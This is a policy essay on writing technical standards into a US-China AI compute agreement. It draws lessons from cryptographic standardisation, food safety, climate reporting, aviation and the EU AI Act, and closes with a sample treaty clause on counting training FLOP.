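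The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, designed two small ciphers, Simon and Speck, and published them in 2013. American delegates proposed them to SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on security. Experts from several countries, including allies such as Germany and Japan, opposed the proposal, and it failed in 2018. Nobody had found a practical way to break the full ciphers, but the experts objected that the designers had not properly explained their choices, and they did not want to take the NSA's word that the ciphers were secure.

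The NSA had given them a good reason. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recalls, it had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The method relied on two published constants, and anyone who knew the hidden relationship between them could predict the supposedly random output. NIST and ISO had both standardized it. (Another ISO and IEC committee did adopt Simon and Speck later in 2018, for radio identification tags, so a determined sponsor can sometimes find a friendlier committee.)

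### The price of an unexplained number

An unexplained constant can also cause years of suspicion, even if it is harmless. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many digital signatures use. It derived each curve from a starting number, or *seed*, that the NSA had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

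*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used Claude in October 2026 to find out where the seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the current time in 1997 or 1998. This contradicts the best-known story, that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about giving Bob and Jerry a raise.

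Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Even if the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, it would have had only about a billion (2^30) choices. The most worrying theory involved a search through 2^70, about a trillion times as many. The finding therefore rules that theory out, although nobody knows why about half of the valid seeds were never published.

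Most specialists already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound systems, and offered a bounty for the answer partly for that reason. Somebody at the NSA could have prevented the argument in 1997 by writing down the name of the generator and the time.

A specification for AI verification would contain many constants, such as time limits for location checks, sampling rates and the utilization assumed when records are missing. The committee should publish the source of each one and keep the calculation. If a default utilization of 40 percent comes from tests on three types of chip, a Chinese engineer can repeat the tests, but people may argue for decades over a figure that comes from an American company's confidential data.

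### Planning to replace the algorithms

Even an algorithm that everybody trusts may later prove weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected algorithms. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the problem, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

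Most digital signatures, including those in most attestation, rely on RSA or elliptic curves. The H100 signs its reports with a key on the elliptic curve P-384, and China's SM2 also uses elliptic curves. If somebody learned to calculate secret keys from public ones, a developer could forge reports from any chip that uses these signatures, without opening the chip. The United States and China may therefore both have to replace the signatures in their chips.

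The announcement also created an imbalance that Chinese negotiators are bound to notice. The two American companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. That was probably responsible, but it means the US may enter a future agreement knowing much more than China about which signatures could be forged.

The obvious replacements are *post-quantum* algorithms, which use different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI support the US government's call to adopt them faster, and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that other research from Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. There is no practical attack, but Anthropic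 is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature.

The specification should treat every algorithm as temporary. Each report needs a label listing the algorithms used to sign it, and each algorithm needs a date by which the parties must review it. Each report should carry two signatures that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't defeat both. The specification should also list forbidden algorithms, because otherwise a developer could keep using the weakest one that its chips support.

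Post-quantum signatures are larger, but not enough to be a serious obstacle. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, and one from the strongest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes. If 100,000 chips each signed a report every minute for 30 days, the ML-DSA signatures would fill about 20 terabytes, which is very little for a data centre.

Chips already in use are a harder problem. A factory key for one type of signature may be impossible to change. A software update could give the chip a second, post-quantum key, but the chip would have to sign the new key with the old one. That works only while nobody can forge the old signature. Once someone can, inspectors would have to visit the chips and register the new keys in person, so the parties should start replacing the keys before anyone publishes an attack.

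Old reports would lose some of their value too. Suppose the verifier receives a report in 2027 that shows a forbidden run, and somebody breaks the signature algorithm in 2029. The verifier knows the report is real because it has had a copy since 2027. But the accused government can now claim that the verifier forged it, and other countries can't tell who is right. The two sides could prevent this by exchanging a hash of all the reports every week and signing it with the newest algorithms they have.

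## Writing the standards into the agreement and keeping them current

An SC 42 method for counting FLOP would become binding only when states cited it in an agreement, for example by promising to "calculate training computation according to" a numbered ISO/IEC standard. Lawyers call this *incorporation by reference*. The wording of the citation determines who can change the parties' obligations later.

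| Type of citation | Sample wording | Who can change the obligation | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | "the 2029 edition" | The parties, by amending the agreement | Chips change and the text doesn't |
| Undated | "the current edition" | SC 42 and the national bodies that vote on its drafts | A new edition binds a party that voted against it |
| Adoption by a treaty council | "the edition that the council has adopted" | The parties' representatives | One party blocks every update |

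The undated citation is the most convenient option and probably the least acceptable. SC 42 can pass a draft even if the United States and China both vote against it, so a new edition could loosen the limit without either government's agreement, for example by no longer counting the computation used to generate training data. A US senator who had voted for a limit of 10^26 FLOP might reasonably object if a committee later changed which computation counted toward it.

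The OPCW's rule for laboratories specifies the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025 "or equivalent", which falls somewhere between a dated and an undated reference. That is fine for a standard on keeping good records, because a new edition is unlikely to make a legal chemical plant illegal. But a new edition of a counting method could make a legal training run illegal.

### Food safety: an undated citation

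The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement limits how governments may use food safety and animal and plant health rules to restrict trade. Governments "shall base" these rules on international standards. The WTO explains that the agreement names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, as the source of standards for food. *The SPS Agreement of the World Trade Organization* (Johanson, 2024) describes the standards of Codex and two sister bodies as benchmarks that matter in trade disputes. Because the agreement refers to Codex standards without giving a date, it also covers standards that Codex adopts later.

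The WTO presumes that a government's rule is legal if it follows the international standard. According to the text on the FAO website, a government may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection, but it then has to meet the agreement's requirements on assessing risk.

This gave Codex votes much more weight. In 1995, the year the SPS Agreement took effect, Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The Europeans, who banned such beef, were on the losing side. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won in 1998, mainly because the Europeans had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The Europeans kept the ban and accepted retaliatory tariffs. If a treaty cited SC 42's work, its votes could gain weight in the same way, and more engineers could arrive at meetings with instructions from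 their governments.

The freedom to depart from a standard also wouldn't suit a counting method, since a country could use it to raise its own limit. An AI agreement could let a party count more computation than the method requires, but never less. The WTO's text requires members to "play a full part" in Codex and its sister bodies, within the limits of their resources, and this provision is easier to copy. A similar duty to send experts to SC 42 would make it harder for a government to boycott the committee and then complain about the result.

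### Greenhouse gases: methods that wait for the next period

The climate treaties combine a dated citation with a decision by the parties. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) writes methods for estimating a country's emissions. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, countries must use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines and any later version that the parties agree on. The refinement that the IPCC completed in 2019 therefore did not become compulsory automatically.

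The IPCC's methods for estimating greenhouse gas emissions resemble FLOP counting. Nobody can measure what comes out of every chimney, so a country multiplies an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by an estimate of the emissions per tonne. The IPCC supplies default values for countries without good data of their own, and more demanding methods for those that have it. A method for counting FLOP could likewise include a default utilization rate for sites with poor records.

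The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also had to deal with better science changing a country's obligations. Countries convert methane emissions to carbon dioxide equivalent by multiplying them by a number that represents methane's warming effect. The IPCC raised this number from 21 in 1995 to 28 in 2013. That change alone would have raised the total for a country emitting 10 million tonnes of methane from 210 to 280 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. To prevent this, the protocol applied a revised number only to commitments that the parties adopted after the revision.

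The Kyoto Protocol also had a rule for bad data. If a country's estimate didn't follow the methods, reviewers could substitute a cautious one, and a compliance committee settled the matter if the country objected. Both rules would be useful in an AI agreement, but its methods would need to be updated faster than the 2006 guidelines, which were not refined for thirteen years.

### Aviation: a council, notified differences and audits

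The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts its own standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Two-thirds of its Council, a smaller group of elected member states, must vote in favour. The standard then goes to all members and takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority object. Silence counts as acceptance, so a government can't delay a standard by failing to respond.

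A state that doesn't follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and has 60 days to do so when a standard is amended. ICAO also audits how well each state oversees its own aviation industry and publishes the results (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). ICAO can't ground planes itself, but other states can penalize noncompliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country's oversight falls short, and China recognizes foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO also helps states improve. After its 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train people.

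The approval procedure is worth copying, but the system of differences is not. When a country announces unusual runway markings, airlines can brief their pilots. But a country that announces it doesn't count reinforcement learning still has a higher limit than its rivals.

### A certificate for countries

Trager and Harack, who later led the Oxford survey of verification methods, proposed with colleagues applying the aviation model to AI. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a country might have to license models trained with more than some amount of computation (their example is 10^24 FLOP), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect their own companies, and the organization would check the regulators. It could also inspect companies directly for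 smaller states that asked it to.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a violator usually takes political will, but with these laws in place it would be the default, and governments would need political will to make an exception.

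Trager and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The great powers broadly agree about what they want from aviation, whereas in AI a state might use the monitoring to learn what its rivals can do. Writing good standards for advanced models may also require knowing how companies build them, so the organization could leak secrets even if it never inspected anyone. And if one large market left the strongest version of the agreement, others might follow. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators to keep monitoring from revealing secrets to rivals. They also suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, to ease the conflict of interests. Neither step stops leaks through the writing of standards. They consider that risk significant, but expect some tests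 could go into a standard without revealing much about how companies build their models.

However, leaving inspections to national regulators creates a bigger problem for an agreement between the United States and China. If American officials inspect American companies, China has to trust the government whose compliance is in question. An audit could correctly find that the American regulator has qualified staff and sensible procedures, even if the regulator ignored a secret run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The trade penalty is also harder to apply than in aviation. Airport officials can easily tell where a plane comes from, but a car designed with help from an uncertified model looks like any other car.

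The proposal therefore suits countries that want to comply but need help, or that might be tempted to use lax rules to attract AI companies. The two main rivals would still need to check each other's data centres.

### What happened when European law waited for a committee

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its drafters left the technical details to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, and from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that changed the deadlines.

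| Step | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC deliver the standards | April 2025 | They missed this date and a second one in August 2025, published one standard in October 2026, and were still developing the rest |
| Rules begin for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

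The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to an independent guide titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, six days before the first set of rules would have begun. White, in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, reported from a conference that year that companies had complained they couldn't comply without the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act excessive and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time.

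The European Union blamed the postponement on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their regulators, and it was also under pressure to reduce burdens on business. The delay has a lasting effect because a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin can go on selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to get such systems onto the market. An AI agreement with a similar exemption for existing models would give developers a good reason to train as many as possible before the committee finished the standards.

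The EU did have a fallback, which lets the European Commission write "common specifications" itself if standards fail to appear. But a fallback that still has to be written offers little protection, and both the common specifications and the alternative guidance were late as well.

By comparison, the rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, began on schedule in August 2025, although the Commission had not even requested standards for them by October 2026. Companies could use the Commission's guidelines and a code of practice instead. This is fairly good evidence that obligations should not wait for a committee, but the high-risk standards were also harder to write because they have to turn ideas such as fairness into technical requirements. An OECD economist complained at the conference White covered that standards "don't tell you how to measure good." A standard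 for counting arithmetic operations should be easier to write.

Governments that delegate to standards bodies also find it hard not to interfere in their work. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux*, found that the Commission took an exceptionally active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Their evidence includes many off-the-record conversations, which readers can't check, but they report that the Commission itself admits the interference. The US and Chinese governments would probably interfere at least as much.

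### A sample clause

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at a panel in July 2025 that the typical standards cycle was "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). An agreement can work around this by citing a standard for the parts that change slowly and putting the rest in an annex. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) recommends a similar structure for a broader UN instrument, with a common framework for testing advanced models in one of its annexes. A clause on counting might read as follows.

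1. The parties count training computation with the 2029 edition of the SC 42 method. A later edition applies only when every party has accepted it.
2. A technical annex lists chips, number formats and how much each kind of operation counts. A group of experts from the parties must propose an entry within 60 days of learning about a new chip or format. The entry takes effect 30 days later unless a party objects and gives technical reasons. The group may not change the limit or decide which activities count as training.
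3. Until the annex covers a new kind of operation, each one counts as one FLOP, or as the number of listed operations it replaces if that is higher. If the parties can't agree on an entry, this rule stays in force.
4. A training run follows the annex that was in force when it started. After 90 days, the newest annex applies to the rest of the run.
5. Any party may take a disputed measurement to a panel of three. Each side picks one member from a list that the parties agreed on in advance, and these two pick the chair. If they can't agree within ten days, they draw a name from the list by lot.
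6. The panel gives the same records or hardware to three laboratories, at least one of them in a third country, and none of them sees the others' results. Within 45 days, it reports a figure and a margin of error. The figure applies until the parties agree on another. The parties decide whether anyone has broken the agreement.

The third paragraph matters most. An expiry date would also put pressure on the parties to update the method, but if they failed, the agreement would have no method. A party that disliked being counted could then just wait for the method to expire. The chemical weapons treaty had no default percentage for mixtures, and its members took twelve years to agree on one.

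The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The lottery in the fifth paragraph is meant to prevent a similar breakdown. Without it, a government that expects to lose a case could make sure that nobody is available to hear it.

### Testing the clause on a new number format

Six months after the agreement takes effect, a Chinese company could start selling a chip that stores each number as its logarithm. The chip would multiply numbers by adding their logarithms, which takes much less circuitry than ordinary multiplication. The annex lists 16-bit and 8-bit formats but no logarithmic ones. A developer could then plan a run with 1.6 × 10^26 of the new operations.

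The expert group trains the same small model to the same quality on both kinds of chip. The old chips need 10^21 FLOP and the new ones need 2 × 10^21 operations, so the group proposes to count each new operation as half a FLOP.

| Rule | Total for the run | Does the model need testing first? |
|---|---:|---|
| Count only the listed formats | 0 | No |
| Fallback: one FLOP each | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
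| New entry: half a FLOP each | 0.8 × 10^26 | No |

The new entry takes up to 90 days. SC 42 would take even longer, since its quickest kind of document needs an eight-week ballot after drafting. In 90 days, a developer with 100,000 chips could complete three 30-day runs, all of which would count as zero without the fallback. Under the fallback, the developer must have the model tested from the first day. This requirement is inconvenient but doesn't amount to a ban, and it gives the developer a good reason to send the laboratories some chips quickly.

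The United States might then object to the new entry to keep the fallback in place, since the fallback makes Chinese developers' totals look twice as large as they should. China would take the matter to the panel. If the three laboratories estimated 0.45, 0.50 and 0.58 FLOP per operation, the run's total would be between 0.72 and 0.93 × 10^26 FLOP, below the limit in every case. The objection would have gained the United States about a month and a half.

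A run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations would be harder to judge, because the same estimates give totals from 0.86 to 1.10 × 10^26, on both sides of the limit. No panel can resolve that disagreement, but the parties could agree in advance to test the model in such cases. This is a small burden if the rule only requires testing. If the rule prohibited the run altogether, the parties would argue much more over small differences in the estimates.

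The clause has weaknesses that better drafting won't fix. The laboratories measured the new format on a model that took 10^21 FLOP, and it might be more or less useful at a scale 100,000 times larger, so the group would have to repeat the comparison on bigger runs. It would also have to examine what counts as one operation. An analog chip that multiplies and adds 1,000 pairs of numbers in a single step should count as about 2,000 FLOP, not one. If better algorithms make 10^26 the wrong limit, the count will still be correct, but only governments can change the limit.

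### Military computing

The Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exemptions across its sample. Unpublished rules often govern military AI instead, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Trager and colleagues also left military AI out of their proposal. They expected arms control to be slow, and hoped that methods for monitoring civilian AI would later help with military AI.

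A blanket exemption for military sites would undermine a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a government could avoid the limit by labelling a data centre as military. The chemical weapons treaty has no such exemption and relies on managed access to protect military secrets. An AI agreement could take a similar approach by having military sites report only their total computation and largest single run, through an information barrier.

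If the governments refused even that, they could exempt a fixed amount of computing instead of a category of users. Each party might keep the equivalent of 5,000 H100s away from inspectors. At 35 percent utilization, these would need about 22 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. They would draw roughly 5 megawatts, so a meter on the power line outside the fence could show whether the site had grown much, provided it had no generator running inside. The annex would have to define the allowance in FLOP per second and convert it to megawatts again for each generation of chips, because newer chips do more arithmetic with the same power.

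### Who can take part and who can read the text

Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that have no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. Under the sample clause, countries outside the agreement could vote on new editions of the SC 42 method through their national standards bodies, but would have no say in the annex. Denying them a vote on the annex seems about right, since they wouldn't be accepting any limits. But they may know something useful, particularly if they host data centres or make chip components, and so may independent researchers. The expert group could therefore publish each proposed entry and take comments from anyone during the 30 days before it takes effect.

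Outsiders can comment on a standard only if they can read it. ISO and IEC own the copyright in their standards and sell most of them, commonly for 100 to 200 Swiss francs each. A foreign ministry can afford this, but a treaty that binds states should not have its main definition behind a paywall. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a request for access to four standards, three of them on toy safety. It held that such standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. An international agreement would have no such court, so the negotiators would have to settle the terms of public access beforehand.

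Free publication has some good precedents. ITU, the IETF and the IPCC publish their standards or guidelines free of charge, and ISO and IEC give away some of the documents that JTC 1 produces. The Trusted Computing Group still offers its specification for security chips free on its website, even though ISO and IEC sell the international standard based on it. The American and Chinese engineers who draft the counting method could likewise keep the right to publish their text free. They should get this right in writing before they submit the draft to SC 42, because afterwards they would have much less to bargain with.

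Translation needs a similar arrangement. ISO's official languages are English, French and Russian, but China would surely expect the Chinese text of an agreement to have equal legal force. If the only Chinese version of the method were a later translation, the two governments could argue over the word for "utilization". To avoid this, the drafters could write the definitions in English and Chinese from the start and have each side's engineers work through the same example run.
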